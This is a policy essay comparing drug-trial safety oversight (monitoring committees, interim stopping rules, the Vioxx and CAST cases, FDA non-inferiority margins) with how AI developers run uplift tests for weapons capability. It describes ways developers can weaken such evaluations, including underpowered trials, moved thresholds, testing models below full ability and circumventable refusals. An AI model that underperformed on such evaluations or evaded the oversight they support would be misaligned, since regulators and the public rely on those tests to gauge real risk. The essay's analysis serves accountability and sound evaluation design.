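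Committee meetings usually have an open session followed by a closed one. In the open session, company staff and the trial's doctors can discuss enrollment, dropouts and late paperwork with the committee. They then leave, and the members compare deaths, side effects and benefits. Members need to see the benefits even when their main concern is safety, because a side effect that would be unacceptable in a useless drug may be tolerable in one that prevents deaths.

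After most meetings, the committee recommends that the trial continue as designed. It can also recommend a lower dose, a warning to participants, a pause in enrollment or an end to the trial. The company makes the final decision. If it rejects a recommendation based on serious side effects, it must still investigate whether it is legally required to report those effects to the FDA. The agency can ask for the committee's records after the trial ends.

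### Why early results need a stricter test

Suppose a drug does nothing, and a committee tests the trial results five times, at equal intervals, and stops the trial the first time the p-value falls below 0.05. The chance of a false positive is about 14%, compared with 5% for a single test. Five independent tests would raise it to 23%, but each test here includes the data from the earlier ones, so the results tend to agree. In simulations reported in *Approaches to analyzing binary data for large-scale A/B testing*, even two tests raised the chance above 8%.

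A committee that stops a trial at the first "significant" result can announce a benefit that doesn't exist. *Guidance on interim analysis methods in clinical trials* (Ciolino, Kaizer and Bonner, 2023) illustrates this with a simulated trial in which both treatments had the same 30% success rate. When each group had 143 patients, treatment had succeeded for 45 patients in one group and 29 in the other, and the p-value was 0.042. By the end of the trial, the groups were about two and a half times as large, but the gap was still 16 patients and the p-value was 0.212.

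Statisticians prevent this by using stricter thresholds. The O'Brien-Fleming rule is strictest at the start, when there are few data and the results swing widely. For five equally spaced looks, the difference between the groups at look number *k* must be at least

2.04 × √(5 ÷ k)

standard errors from zero. (The standard error measures how much the difference would typically vary by chance.) The Pocock rule instead uses the same threshold each time. Both keep the overall chance of a false positive at 5%.

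| Look | Share of data collected | p-value needed, O'Brien-Fleming | p-value needed, Pocock |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 0.000005 | 0.016 |
| 2 | 40% | 0.0013 | 0.016 |
| 3 | 60% | 0.008 | 0.016 |
| 4 | 80% | 0.023 | 0.016 |
| 5 | 100% | 0.041 | 0.016 |

The misleading result in the simulated trial came about 40% of the way through, when O'Brien-Fleming would have required a p-value of 0.0013. The rule also keeps the threshold for the final test close to the usual 0.05, which is one reason sponsors like it. It requires few extra patients. *Comparison of two strategies for initiating renal replacement therapy*, the plan for a trial of when to start dialysis in intensive care, called for 560 patients with three looks under this rule, compared with 546 for a single test at the end.

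These thresholds are for stopping a trial because the treatment works. Committees normally need less proof to stop a trial for harm. In the blood pressure example, 45 strokes in one group against 25 in the other gives a p-value of about 0.02. If the pill group had fewer strokes, that evidence would be far too weak to stop early and declare a benefit, but if the pill group had more, it could be enough to stop for harm. A committee that checks often for harm will raise some false alarms, and a false alarm can end the development of a good drug.

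A committee can also recommend stopping a trial for futility, meaning that it has little chance of succeeding. Ciolino and colleagues describe a trial of intensive blood sugar control after a stroke. The trial stopped after enrolling 1,151 of a planned 1,400 patients. About 21% had recovered well in each group, so there was little reason to give more patients the treatment. But such forecasts can be wrong, and Biogen argued that it had stopped its two aducanumab trials because of a mistaken one.

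Ciolino and colleagues advise committees to treat all these rules as guides. A committee may see a result cross the threshold for benefit and still want more safety data, or it may learn that a similar drug has harmed people elsewhere. That flexibility is sensible, but it makes the members' judgment more important, and therefore their independence too.

### What the law requires and who pays

US rules require a committee only for emergency trials that enroll patients without their consent, for example because the patients are unconscious. For other research, the FDA only gives advice. Its current guidance, *Establishment and Operation of Clinical Trial Data Monitoring Committees* (2006), recommends a committee for any controlled trial that compares rates of death or serious illness. It says that most other studies, including early trials and short trials of symptom relief, don't need one.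 A committee is also of little use if a trial will finish before the members can meet, which is a problem for AI uplift tests that take an afternoon.

The 2024 draft would replace this advice. In July 2026, the FDA said the draft was not final or in effect, and in September it still listed the 2006 version as final.

Because committees are mostly optional, a company can run a risky trial without one. Merck had no committee for a trial testing whether its drug Vioxx could delay Alzheimer's disease in people with mild memory problems. The company disclosed this only in December 2001, when the FDA asked about deaths among patients on the drug.

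The company generally appoints the members, often picks the chair, and pays them for their time. The 2006 guidance advises companies to keep people with "serious conflicts of interest" off the committee and to disclose milder conflicts to the other members. The stricter draft guidance recommends, but does not require, that members have no ongoing financial relationship with the company or its direct competitors, apart from their pay for serving.

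The FDA also warns against defining independence too rigidly. The people who know most about a disease have often worked with the companies that make drugs for it, and a committee without their expertise might miss a problem. This is an argument for allowing members with past ties to companies, but it doesn't explain why the company has to choose them, since a university or a public agency could choose equally knowledgeable members and bill the company.

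### A heart drug that killed patients

The best-known example of a committee stopping a harmful trial is the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST), which the National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute sponsored. In the 1980s, doctors gave many heart attack survivors drugs to suppress irregular heartbeats. Survivors with irregular heartbeats were more likely to die, so it seemed reasonable to expect that suppressing them would save lives. CAST enrolled patients whose irregular beats the drugs had already suppressed and randomly assigned them to continue with a drug or take a placebo.

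By the spring of 1989, after an average of ten months, 56 of the 730 patients on encainide or flecainide had died, compared with 22 of the 725 on a placebo. The committee recommended stopping both drugs, and the institute agreed. Doctors had been prescribing them because of their effect on a surrogate endpoint.

An earlier warning had gone unpublished. *Why we need easy access to all data from all clinical trials* describes a trial of a similar drug in which nine patients died on the drug and one on the placebo. It estimates that drugs of this class caused about 50,000 premature deaths a year in the United States in the 1980s. The estimate is rough, but the number was probably large, because the drugs were popular and CAST found more than twice the risk of death.

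However, CAST was a favorable setting for a committee because its sponsor was a public agency that had no drug to sell and lost no revenue by stopping the trial. A company with a lucrative product has more reason to resist stopping.

### What Merck's committee saw

Merck's VIGOR trial put a committee in that position. Vioxx was a painkiller that Merck hoped would be easier on the stomach than older drugs. In 1999 the company enrolled 8,076 patients with rheumatoid arthritis and randomly assigned them to Vioxx or naproxen, a common older painkiller. The trial succeeded on its main question. Berman (2021) reports in *How Vioxx Exposed Conflicts of Interest at the Food and Drug Administration* that serious stomach and bowel problems such as bleeding were less than half as common on Vioxx.

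The five committee members also saw a growing difference in heart problems. By November 1999, 79 patients on Vioxx had died or had serious heart problems, compared with 41 on naproxen. With groups of equal size, a split that uneven would happen by chance less than once in a thousand trials. At their last meeting, in December, the members decided the difference was not serious enough to stop the trial, but asked Merck to analyze the heart problems as soon as possible.

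The committee later explained that it could not tell whether Vioxx was causing heart attacks or naproxen was preventing them. VIGOR had no placebo group to settle the question, though there was little evidence that naproxen protected the heart. The answer would matter more to doctors deciding on future prescriptions than to the patients in the trial, because either way those on Vioxx were having more heart problems than they would have had on naproxen. The better argument for continuing the trial was that they were also having fewer dangerous stomach bleeds, and the committee had to weigh that benefit against the harm to the heart.

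Several outside experts later said that the trial should have stopped. They were speaking to National Public Radio (NPR), whose 2006 investigation *Allegations of Conflicts of Interest* (2006), a post on a health policy blog, quotes at length. NPR found that the committee was much less independent than patients might have assumed:

- The chair, the rheumatologist Michael Weinblatt, owned $73,000 of Merck stock with his wife when he took the job.
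- Before the last patients had finished treatment, he signed a contract to advise Merck for 12 days over two years at $5,000 a day, or $60,000 in total.
- Another member, David Bjorkman, had given paid talks for Merck in the summer of 1999, which he said he had forgotten.
- A Merck employee attended every meeting, including the private deliberations, and wrote the minutes.

Weinblatt replied that he had used his independent medical judgment throughout, and that the committee had finished its work before he signed the contract. Some evidence supports him, since he insisted on analyzing the heart problems when Merck wanted to wait. The stock was also a weak incentive, because even a 10% fall in Merck's share price would have cost the couple only about $7,300. The contract is harder to defend, because a chair who expects such work has a reason to stay on good terms with the company. The employee's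 presence may have done more damage than the stock or the contract, because it could have let Merck see results it was not supposed to see. Merck's lawyer denied that it had inhibited discussion.

### The missing heart attacks

Merck gave in to Weinblatt's demand on the condition, which he accepted, that it would analyze only the heart problems reported up to a cut-off date one month before the trial ended. The trial continued to count stomach problems for that last month. Thomas Schnitzer, one of the trial's investigators, told the trade magazine Pharm Exec that the committee had set the cut-off date. Both accounts could be true if Merck proposed the date and the committee adopted it.

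Three of the 20 heart attacks among Vioxx patients came after the cut-off, and the November 2000 article in the *New England Journal of Medicine* left them out. The naproxen group had four heart attacks, so the omission reduced the ratio from five to about four. The journal's editors later said the omission also supported a misleading claim that only patients who already needed aspirin for their hearts faced the extra risk.

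The article's wording probably misled more readers than the missing cases did. For stomach problems, it gave the risk on Vioxx relative to naproxen, about 0.5. For heart attacks, Berman points out, it reversed the comparison and gave the risk on naproxen relative to Vioxx, 0.2. Both numbers were small, so a hurried doctor might not have noticed that the second meant a fivefold risk on Vioxx. The fuller data that Merck sent to the FDA showed a 2.37-fold risk (95% confidence interval 1.39 to 4.06) of serious cardiovascular problems, a category that includes more than heart attacks.

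The journal eventually asked for a correction. It had concluded that the article misrepresented the heart data and that Merck knew about the additional events before publication, according to Pink Sheet's *Merck’s Vioxx Conduct Receives Passing Grade In Review By Outside Firm*. Merck's board commissioned a former federal judge to review the company's conduct, and the review cost Merck about $21 million. The judge found that management had "acted with integrity," according to the Los Angeles Times' *Merck-Funded Study Backs It on Vioxx Issue*.

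Another committee settled whether Vioxx harmed the heart. Merck was also testing whether the drug prevented colon polyps, this time against a placebo, so naproxen could not explain any difference. In that trial, 46 of 1,287 patients on Vioxx had a heart attack, stroke or similar event, compared with 26 of 1,299 on the placebo. The committee recommended stopping the trial, and Merck withdrew Vioxx from the market on September 30, 2004 (Nissen 2006, *ADAPT*). So a committee for a company trial can act against the company's interest, and the company can accept its advice at enormous cost. But the evidence was much easier to interpret than in VIGOR, so comparing the two committees can't show how much the conflicts of interest had mattered.

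### When a committee disagreed with a press release

A committee normally works in private, and the public learns little about its disagreements with the sponsor. AstraZeneca's US trial of its COVID-19 vaccine was an exception. On March 22, 2021, the company announced that the vaccine had reduced symptomatic infections by 79% compared with a placebo. The figure came from 141 cases among 32,449 participants, according to BioSpace's *U.S. Officials*.

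That night, the committee wrote to AstraZeneca and two federal agencies to object. Early the next morning, the National Institute of Allergy and Infectious Diseases made public the concern that outdated data might have given an "incomplete view" of how well the vaccine worked, as Gale (2021) reported. The committee's letter soon leaked. It put the vaccine's efficacy at 69% to 74%, according to ContagionLive's *NIAID, Review Board Challenges New AstraZeneca COVID-19 Vaccine Data* (2021).

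AstraZeneca responded that it had planned the interim analysis in advance, using data up to February 17, and that a preliminary look at the fuller data gave consistent results (HCPLive, *AstraZeneca Responds to Outdated Data Claim*, 2021). Three days after its first announcement, the company published an updated figure of 76%, based on 190 cases, which was above the committee's range and only three points below the original claim. The company had announced a month-old figure when the committee knew that newer data looked less favorable, but it had not invented or switched anything.

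The dispute may have hurt confidence in a vaccine that worked, which is a reason for committees to settle disputes privately when they can. The US government had helped pay for this trial, and the National Institutes of Health had set up the committee to oversee several companies' vaccine trials, so its members could write to public officials who were willing to publish their objection. Most committees lack this option because, in an ordinary company trial, they report to the company alone. If the company rejects their advice, members may have little recourse except to resign.

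## How do developers test for uplift now, and why does a weak test favor them?

An AI developer can test its model for uplift without a regulator, a registry or an outside committee, and it decides how large the test will be. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) lists ten earlier studies of help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) weapons, most of which involved no more than about 30 people or teams. The paper's own trial, with 527 participants, is one of the largest so far. It is also a developer's test, since seven of the eleven authors did the work at Amazon; the other four belong to the research firm Nemesys Insights.

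### Amazon's trial

Amazon tested whether an unreleased model helped non-experts plan an attack better than a web search did. The researchers invited more than 7,000 people and checked the backgrounds of the more than 2,000 who registered. They excluded anyone with too much expertise and, except in the nuclear part, anyone with no relevant training. They in effect ran four separate trials, one for each type of weapon, with 35 to 49 people in each group.

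Each trial had three groups. The control group planned for one day with web search but no model, and the treatment group planned for one day with the model. The crossover group planned without the model on the first day and used it to revise the same plans on the second.

This design measures two kinds of uplift. Comparing the treatment group's plans with the other two groups' first-day plans shows how much the model helps people who start from scratch. Comparing the crossover group's two versions shows how much it helps people improve an existing plan. Nobody revised a plan without the model, though, so some of the improvement may have come from the extra four hours of work, which would make the model look more dangerous than it is.

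A pool of 67 experts graded the plans. At least two technical specialists and two specialists in areas such as terrorism or law enforcement scored each plan, without knowing whether its author had used the model. Staff first removed remarks that would have revealed this, such as "the LLM told me."

The researchers set their criteria in advance. An improvement counted as "material uplift" only if it equaled at least 10% of the scale on which experts scored it and was statistically significant after a Bonferroni correction, which demands stronger evidence the more comparisons researchers make. Both conditions had to hold for new plans and for revised ones. An overall finding of uplift also required the model to meet three supporting criteria, on the quality of its instructions, how often it gave them, and how likely experts thought the plans were to work.

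By these criteria, Gupta and colleagues confirmed uplift only in the radiological trial. The model also improved some operational parts of existing chemical plans, but not enough to meet the criteria. Experts rated the instruction as expert-level or better in 69% of the model-assisted chemical plans and 68% of the radiological ones. They rated instruction only in plans written with the model, so these ratings don't measure how much the model added.

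Amazon then retrained the model and updated its filters. Gupta and colleagues write that the revised model no longer met the criteria when Amazon tested it again. They describe the first test, which found uplift, in detail, but say almost nothing about the second and don't give its results or number of participants.

The trial was still much better than most, and Amazon published a result unfavorable to itself. But the article cites no public registration, so outsiders can't confirm that the criteria were set in advance. Its summary table lists the trial as randomized, yet the description of how participants were assigned mentions only balancing the groups by their experience with language models.

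The decision rule is a bigger problem. If the model's true effect were exactly 10% of the scale, the measured effect would fall below 10% about half the time, even in an enormous trial. Each further condition makes the test more likely to miss a real effect. Strict rules stop a drug company from claiming a benefit that is due to luck, but in a test for harm they make it harder to conclude that the model is dangerous.

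### Trials run by outsiders

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the closest independent counterpart, a trial the researchers ran at Active Site, a research organization in Massachusetts. In the summer of 2025 they randomly assigned 153 novices to use either the internet alone or the internet plus the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. For eight weeks the participants attempted biology laboratory tasks with materials chosen to be safe. The researchers registered the trial before it began, and the staff who judged the work did not know who had used a model.

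Four of the 77 people with models (5.2%) completed the core tasks, compared with 5 of the 76 without (6.6%). The risk ratio was 0.79, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.24 to 2.62, so the data are consistent with models cutting the success rate by three-quarters or more than doubling it. Hong and colleagues had expected about 19% of one group and 40% of the other to succeed, and they acknowledge that with so few successes the trial was too small to detect most effects. People with models did better on four of the five tasks and got further at 21 of 22 intermediate steps, which suggests that the models helped modestly.

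The trial also had ties to the industry. The Frontier Model Forum, an association of large AI developers, paid part of the cost and had a representative on the advisory board that authorized publication. Staff at six developers helped with the design and operations, but the funders had no authority over the trial's design or execution. If control matters more than payment, as Nejstgaard's split of the drug trials suggests, this arrangement is safer than Amazon's.

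*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) tested models from the same period and got a very different result. Most of the researchers work at Scale AI, which supplies data to AI developers, or SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit. They gave 57 novices difficult biology questions and programming tasks, allowing up to 13 hours for some. Novices with models were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet (interval 2.63 to 6.87). They also beat experts on three of the four question sets that had expert scores.

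Both results can be right, because one trial measured answers on a computer and the other measured work at a laboratory bench. A developer that wants a reassuring result could choose laboratory work, the harder endpoint, and could defend that choice because laboratory work is closer to the real harm.

### Almost nobody tests conventional military capability

These trials all concerned biology or CBRN weapons. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, compares twelve developers' published policies. Its table of the threats they cover includes biological weapons, cyberattacks and automated AI research. No developer's entry lists conventional military capability, even though six of the eight companies on the War Department's May 2026 list for classified networks appear in the table, counting xAI's entry as SpaceX's. The gap is partial,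 because cyberattacks have military uses.

The gap remains in newer policies. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) covers CBRN weapons, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, machine-learning research and misalignment (AI systems pursuing goals their makers did not intend). OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) tracks biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement. In May 2026, OpenAI still called that framework the foundation of how it manages the most serious risks (OpenAI, 2026).

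Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) comes closest. The July version lists weapons development among the fields in which AI that automates the work of top research teams could upset the global balance of power. For now, though, Anthropic evaluates this threat only in AI research, partly because that is easier to assess.

Developers report their tests unevenly even for unconventional weapons. Sofi (2026), a policy researcher at Virginia Tech, argues in *The World Has Arms Control Regimes, But AI Companies Are Not Answering to Them* that developers concentrate on pandemics and pay much less attention to chemical attacks and explosives. He also notes that Anthropic advertised for a policy manager to work on chemical weapons and high-yield explosives, so the company may be testing more than it publishes.

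A rare exception is Apertus, an open model built by Swiss public institutions led by ETH Zurich, EPFL and the national supercomputing center. *Apertus v1.5 Technical Report* (Xu, Turki and colleagues, 2026) includes "Dual Use and Insurgency" among the manual evaluations done before release, separately from CBRN weapons and hacking. The evaluation takes up about a page at most, and it was probably not a trial with a comparison group. But this public project included the subject with far less money than OpenAI has.

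There are defensible reasons for the gap. Developers' policies focus on harm that a few people could do to thousands, and armies already have officers who can plan convoys. Military help also has lawful buyers, but these include the developers' own customers, and a public limit on military uplift might cover a capability that a company is selling to the Pentagon.

### Why a small trial suits the developer

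A company testing whether its drug works has good reason to pay for a large trial, because a small one may miss a real benefit and keep the drug from being approved. An AI developer that hopes for a null result (no statistically clear difference between the groups) has the opposite incentive, because a smaller trial is more likely to miss real uplift.

Suppose 3 of 30 people (10%) plan a successful relief convoy without the model and 6 of 30 (20%) succeed with it. The 95% confidence interval for the difference is

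0.10 ± 1.96 × √(0.1 × 0.9 ÷ 30 + 0.2 × 0.8 ÷ 30) ≈ 0.10 ± 0.18

or from about −8 to +28 percentage points. The interval includes zero, so the developer can truthfully report "no significant uplift." If the model really does double the success rate from 10% to 20%, a trial of this size will miss the effect about four times in five.

The remedy is to choose a margin in advance, which is the largest harmful effect that a test must rule out before a product counts as acceptable. With a margin of 10 points, the whole interval has to lie below +10. The trial with 30 people per group fails, because its interval reaches +28. If 10% of people succeed without the model and the model truly adds nothing, a 90% chance of passing requires

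n = 2 × 0.1 × 0.9 × (1.96 + 1.28)² ÷ 0.10² ≈ 190

people in each group.

| People per group | Success without and with the model | 95% interval for the difference | Significant uplift? | Rules out 10 points? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 10% and 20% | −8 to +28 points | No | No |
| 190 | 10% and 10% | −6 to +6 points | No | Yes |
| 190 | 10% and 20% | +3 to +17 points | Yes | No |

A developer that only has to avoid a significant result passes in the first two rows. One that has to rule out an effect as large as the margin passes only in the second row, so it has a reason to run a larger trial. Amazon's 10% threshold sets the smallest effect that counts as uplift, but it doesn't give Amazon that reason because the test doesn't have to rule out an effect of that size.

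Cutting the margin to 5 points raises the number of people needed from about 190 to about 760 per group. The number also depends on the base rate. If 30% of people succeed without the model, a 10-point margin requires about 440 per group. A short exercise is still affordable. Two groups of 190 people working for three hours is 1,140 hours, or $57,000 at $50 an hour, before the cost of recruiting and grading. That is very little compared with a Pentagon contract. An eight-week laboratory trial is far more expensive, and the developers' complaint about cost would be fair there.

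The margin also has to suit the task. In Hong's trial, the interval for the difference in the main endpoint runs from about −10 to +7 points, so the trial would pass with a 10-point margin. But the risk ratio could be as high as 2.62, so the trial can't rule out that models more than double the success rate. When very few people succeed without help, a limit on the ratio is stricter and probably more sensible.

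Besides small size, careless volunteers, crude grading and dropouts also tend to make two groups look alike. Hong and colleagues counted everyone they had assigned, including 25 people who left early or missed too many sessions. Drug researchers usually do the same, because it keeps the randomly assigned groups intact and seldom makes a drug look better than it is. But in a test for harm, it can hide an effect. On a task that involved growing cells, 69% of all participants with models succeeded, compared with 55% of those without (p = 0.059). Among people who attended regularly, 80% succeeded with models and 63% without (p = 0.025). Leaving people out can unbalance the groups, so the second result isn't necessarily more accurate, and Hong and colleagues were right to report both. A developer that reported only the first could say it had found no effect.

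The industry group Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments* advises caution about negative results, because they may reflect a flawed design or a real effect "masked by statistical noise." But it sets no minimum sample size and no margin.

### When the FDA made companies rule out a risk

The FDA faced a similar problem with diabetes drugs, which it had approved because they lowered blood sugar. In 2007 the cardiologist Steven Nissen and a colleague pooled 42 trials of the diabetes drug Avandia and found that the odds of a heart attack were 43% higher among patients who took it. Most of the trials were too small or too short to show this alone, so anyone who checked one of them for heart attacks would have found no significant increase and been reassured.

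In December 2008 the FDA shifted the burden of proof on heart risk to the makers of new drugs for type 2 diabetes. It told them to compare the rate of major heart problems among patients taking the drug with the rate in a control group. Before approval, the upper end of the 95% confidence interval for the risk ratio had to be below 1.8. If it was between 1.3 and 1.8, the company generally had to run another trial after approval to show that it was below 1.3. The guidance was formally advice, but companies treated it as a requirement.

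A company could no longer benefit from a small trial. With equal groups and a drug that truly adds no risk, a 90% chance of passing requires roughly

4 × (1.96 + 1.28)² ÷ (ln margin)²

heart problems across the trial. That is about 122 for a margin of 1.8 and about 610 for 1.3. Since only a few percent of patients have a heart attack or stroke in a given year, companies had to follow thousands of patients for years. (The upper limit of 2.62 in Hong's trial would have failed both margins.)

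The trials generally found no overall increase in major heart problems, but they did show effects the FDA had not expected. The drug saxagliptin led to 27% more hospital admissions for heart failure. Empagliflozin cut deaths from heart disease and stroke by 38% in a trial of high-risk patients, which changed how doctors treat diabetes. The short blood sugar trials would not have shown either effect.

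Critics said the rule cost too much for the amount of harm found under it. In 2018 the FDA's advisers voted 10 to 9 to keep it. The agency withdrew the rule in March 2020 and proposed that companies instead study more patients for longer, including older and sicker ones, without having to rule out a fixed ratio.

That was a reasonable decision for diabetes drugs, because more than ten years of large trials had reassured the FDA about the main types. The same reasoning is a weaker argument against margins for AI models. A new model is usually more capable than the last one, so a clean result for this year's model is weak evidence about next year's.

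### How the biases of drug trials carry over

Nearly all the ways a drug company can influence a trial have a counterpart in an uplift test, though some work in the opposite direction.

| In a drug trial | In an uplift test |
|---|---|
| The company studies questions that help sales | The developer leaves out military planning |
| A weak comparator makes the drug look better | Strong tools in the comparison group make the model look harmless |
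| The company excludes patients likely to be harmed | The developer recruits people who use chatbots badly |
| A low dose hides side effects | The developer tests the model below its full ability |
| An easy endpoint exaggerates the benefit | A pass mark that almost nobody reaches hides the uplift |
| The company switches endpoints | The developer moves the threshold |
| The company picks the most flattering analysis | The developer picks the analysis least likely to find uplift |
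| The company leaves a failed trial unpublished | The developer leaves out a run that found uplift |
| The article plays up a weak benefit | "No significant uplift" becomes "no uplift" |

Developers risk testing a model below its full ability even when they don't intend to. Zhang and colleagues found that the models often scored higher on their own than the novices using them did, so the novices were leaving much of the models' ability unused. An attacker with more practice might use more of it. In Hong's trial, 40% of the people with models never uploaded an image for the model to examine, although heavier users did no better on the one task the researchers checked. The Frontier Model Forum advises developers to test versions that rarely refuse requests, because attackers can often get around refusals. But METR found that only seven of the twelve policies included a commitment to draw out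 a model's full capabilities.

A developer can also reduce measured uplift by comparing its model with stronger existing tools. Google DeepMind considers which capabilities other public models already offer when it decides whether a risk is acceptable. This makes sense for a single release, because withholding a model does little good if a rival offers the same help. But suppose three successive models each add 9 points to people's success rate, and the developer compares each with the one before. Each stays within a 10-point margin, but together they add 27 points. The same problem occurs in drug trials when researchers compare each new drug with the previous one and each is slightly worse than the last. Statisticians call this "biocreep." A fixed baseline prevents it. As quoted by METR, OpenAI's threshold for helping novices with biological or chemical threats uses the tools available in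 2021.

Developers move thresholds openly and often give reasons. When a model reaches one of Google DeepMind's alert thresholds, the company may change the threshold if it judges that the model is still far from dangerous. The newsletter article *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* calls the latest version an improvement but criticizes its reliance on internal judgment.

Anthropic's changelog records several such changes. In October 2024 the company replaced evaluations fixed in advance with a requirement to argue that a model was far enough from each threshold. This rightly puts the burden of proof on the company, but it also lets the company choose the evidence after seeing the results. In May 2025, eight days before releasing the first model under its stricter security standard, it stopped requiring that standard to protect against certain insiders. It explained that theft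 by insiders would add little to the risks in question. In 2026 it revised its threshold for automated research in April and July, and its threshold for new biological and chemical weapons in May.

The biggest change was to what Anthropic must do when a model crosses a threshold. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, the original policy committed the company to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place in time. Anthropic dropped that general commitment in February 2026, arguing that pausing while others continued could put the least careful developers ahead. It now promises to delay only in certain situations, such as when it has a clear lead over competitors.

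Anthropic disclosed these changes, so they aren't outcome switching in the strict sense, and some of the old thresholds may well have been bad. But a developer mostly decides for itself whether such a change is justified, whereas a drug company that changes an endpoint has to persuade the FDA.

### Have developers hidden unfavorable results?

There seems to be no documented case of a developer running an uplift trial, finding a worrying result and suppressing it. Some evidence points against suppression. Amazon published its radiological result. Anthropic reported that people did 2.53 times as well on a biological planning exercise with Claude Opus 4, and Zhang and colleagues write that this result contributed to the company's decision to put the model under stricter safeguards.

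But the FDA had a list of the antidepressant trials companies ran, and nobody outside the AI companies has one for their trials. Outsiders therefore can't tell a suppressed trial from one that never took place. Published reports are also incomplete. Gupta and colleagues cite a review of developers' model reports in which none met a proposed standard for reporting chemical and biological tests. That is evidence of poor reporting, but not necessarily that developers hid bad results.

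Evidence of selective reporting is better for tests on which developers want a high score. In 2025, researchers from several universities and Cohere, a rival developer, reported that Meta had privately tested 27 versions of its models on a popular chatbot leaderboard before it released Llama 4. The leaderboard's rules let companies withhold all but their best results. Its operators disputed parts of the analysis. The case provides little direct evidence about safety tests, but it shows that developers will use this kind of freedom when it helps their product.

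Oostrom compared trials of the same psychiatric drugs under different funders, but nobody appears to have made a similar comparison for AI tests. The studies that Gupta and colleagues list allow only a crude count. Four of the six developer-run studies found no clear uplift or a result below the developer's threshold. Of the four outside studies with a comparison group, one found large uplift, one found a trend toward uplift in only ten people, and two found no significant difference on their main measure. There are far too few studies to show a sponsorship effect, and they used different models, tasks and participants.

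A proper comparison would need several teams to run the same task on the same model, some funded by the developer and some not. That would be hard to arrange, since models go out of date within months and outsiders often rely on developers for money or access. For conventional military uplift, such a comparison is not yet possible because there are no published trials to compare.

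## Could a government reviewer do for military uplift what the FDA does for drugs?

A drug company can't sell a new drug until the FDA accepts its evidence, but testing for conventional military uplift is voluntary for AI developers. In 2023 the psychologist and AI critic Gary Marcus asked Congress for an FDA-like system for AI, and several research groups have since examined the idea.

A government agency could probably measure military uplift fairly well. It is harder to find a part of the US government that has the expertise and doesn't also want to buy the capability.

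### Testing joined to a veto

*An FDA for AI?* (Carpenter and Ezell, 2024) sets out what such an agency would need. Daniel Carpenter is the political scientist who studied the FDA's review deadlines. Under approval regulation, as the paper defines it, a regulator makes a company test a product before release and then uses the results to decide whether to allow the release. Many laws do only half of this. A disclosure rule, for example, can force a company to report its tests but leaves the release decision to the company.

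A regulator that must base its decision on a company's test results has good reason to check how the company tests, and the company has good reason to follow the regulator's instructions because it needs approval. The regulator's standard is also usually higher than the company's own, so the company does more testing than it otherwise would.

If 10% of people succeed in the relief-convoy exercise without the model and the margin is 10 points, a model that adds nothing would pass a trial with 190 people per group about nine times in ten, but a trial with 30 per group only about one time in four. A developer with a harmless model would willingly pay for the larger trial if it had to pass before release, but has no reason to if the reviewer cannot veto the release.

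Carpenter and Ezell describe a second incentive. Drug companies earn more from new drugs than from old ones, so even a profitable company wants the regulator to think well of it when it submits its next application. AI developers release new models every few months, so the same incentive should affect them at least as much.

A veto over military uplift would apply to public release. The government could still buy a vetoed model for its own forces.

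### How well does military uplift fit?

Carpenter and Ezell doubt that the most advanced AI models yet meet the conditions under which approval regulation works for drugs, although they think this could change. The regulator must be able to identify the product and the company, measure the risk, and observe both testing and development. Carpenter and Ezell were writing about catastrophic risks from AI in general, and military uplift fits some of these conditions better than those risks do.

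A drug's molecule stays the same after the FDA approves it, but further training or connections to other software can change what an AI model can do. Developers already supply the Pentagon with what Vincent calls "military-tuned" models. A reviewer would have to test a version that rarely refuses requests and decide how much a model can change before it needs a new test.

Carpenter and Ezell also point out that a failed drug can sit harmlessly on a shelf, whereas someone could steal an unreleased model. They therefore ask whether a company should need approval before training a model. A foreign army would have an obvious reason to steal one, so a veto that applied only at release would not address all of the military risk.

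The companies are much easier to identify, because few can afford to train the most capable models. That may change as training methods become more efficient. Contractors that build military software on top of someone else's model are harder to oversee, and they often know less about the model than its developer does.

Carpenter and Ezell consider measuring the risk one of the two biggest obstacles, along with enforcement. Drug reviewers know to look for liver damage, and have decades of data on how often drugs cause it and what happens next. Nobody can list all of AI's possible harms, let alone their probabilities. Testers tend to look for dangers they have already imagined. For example, the stress tests that regulators ran before the 2008 financial crisis did not include a severe enough fall in house prices.

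Researchers can measure military uplift by counting successful plans in two groups, much as a drug trial counts strokes. But a successful plan in an exercise is a surrogate endpoint, like blood pressure. It suggests that harm could follow but, unlike a stroke, is not a harm in itself, and no public data link it to what happens in a war. A reviewer could therefore measure a 10-point gain precisely and still not know whether it justified blocking the model.

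The FDA learns about most drug trials because companies need its permission to give people an unapproved drug. An uplift trial needs only volunteers, computers and a room, so a developer could run one without any regulator noticing. Even the FDA has trouble making companies finish studies. Carpenter and Ezell cite research on drugs approved in 2008, which found that five years later companies had met only 26 of 85 commitments to do further studies. Close supervision also takes many people. To supervise banks, for example, US agencies employed more than 60,000 examiners in 2022.

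Regulators could detect the training of a large model because it requires so much computing power, but this would not show them what the model could do. A US reviewer also could not veto a model from a Chinese developer such as DeepSeek or Moonshot, although the government would still benefit from knowing how much military uplift it provided. But strict rules don't always drive an industry to laxer countries. Carpenter and Ezell note that Europe's drug rules were once looser than America's and later became more like them.

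### The case for a gate

The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, is more optimistic. Its report *Safe before sale* (2023) draws on interviews with 20 experts and compares general-purpose AI models with the FDA's highest-risk category of medical devices, which includes pacemakers. The institute considers the models at least as complex as those devices and potentially as dangerous, so it recommends that developers prove their models safe before release, with outside audits and a regulator that can examine the evidence directly.

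Putting the burden of proof on developers would remove their reason to prefer small trials. The institute acknowledges that compliance costs could favor large companies, that the FDA mostly judges products for narrow uses, and that regulators can come to depend on the industry's experts. Regulators would find that dependence especially hard to avoid for military uplift, because many experts on it work for the armed forces or their suppliers.

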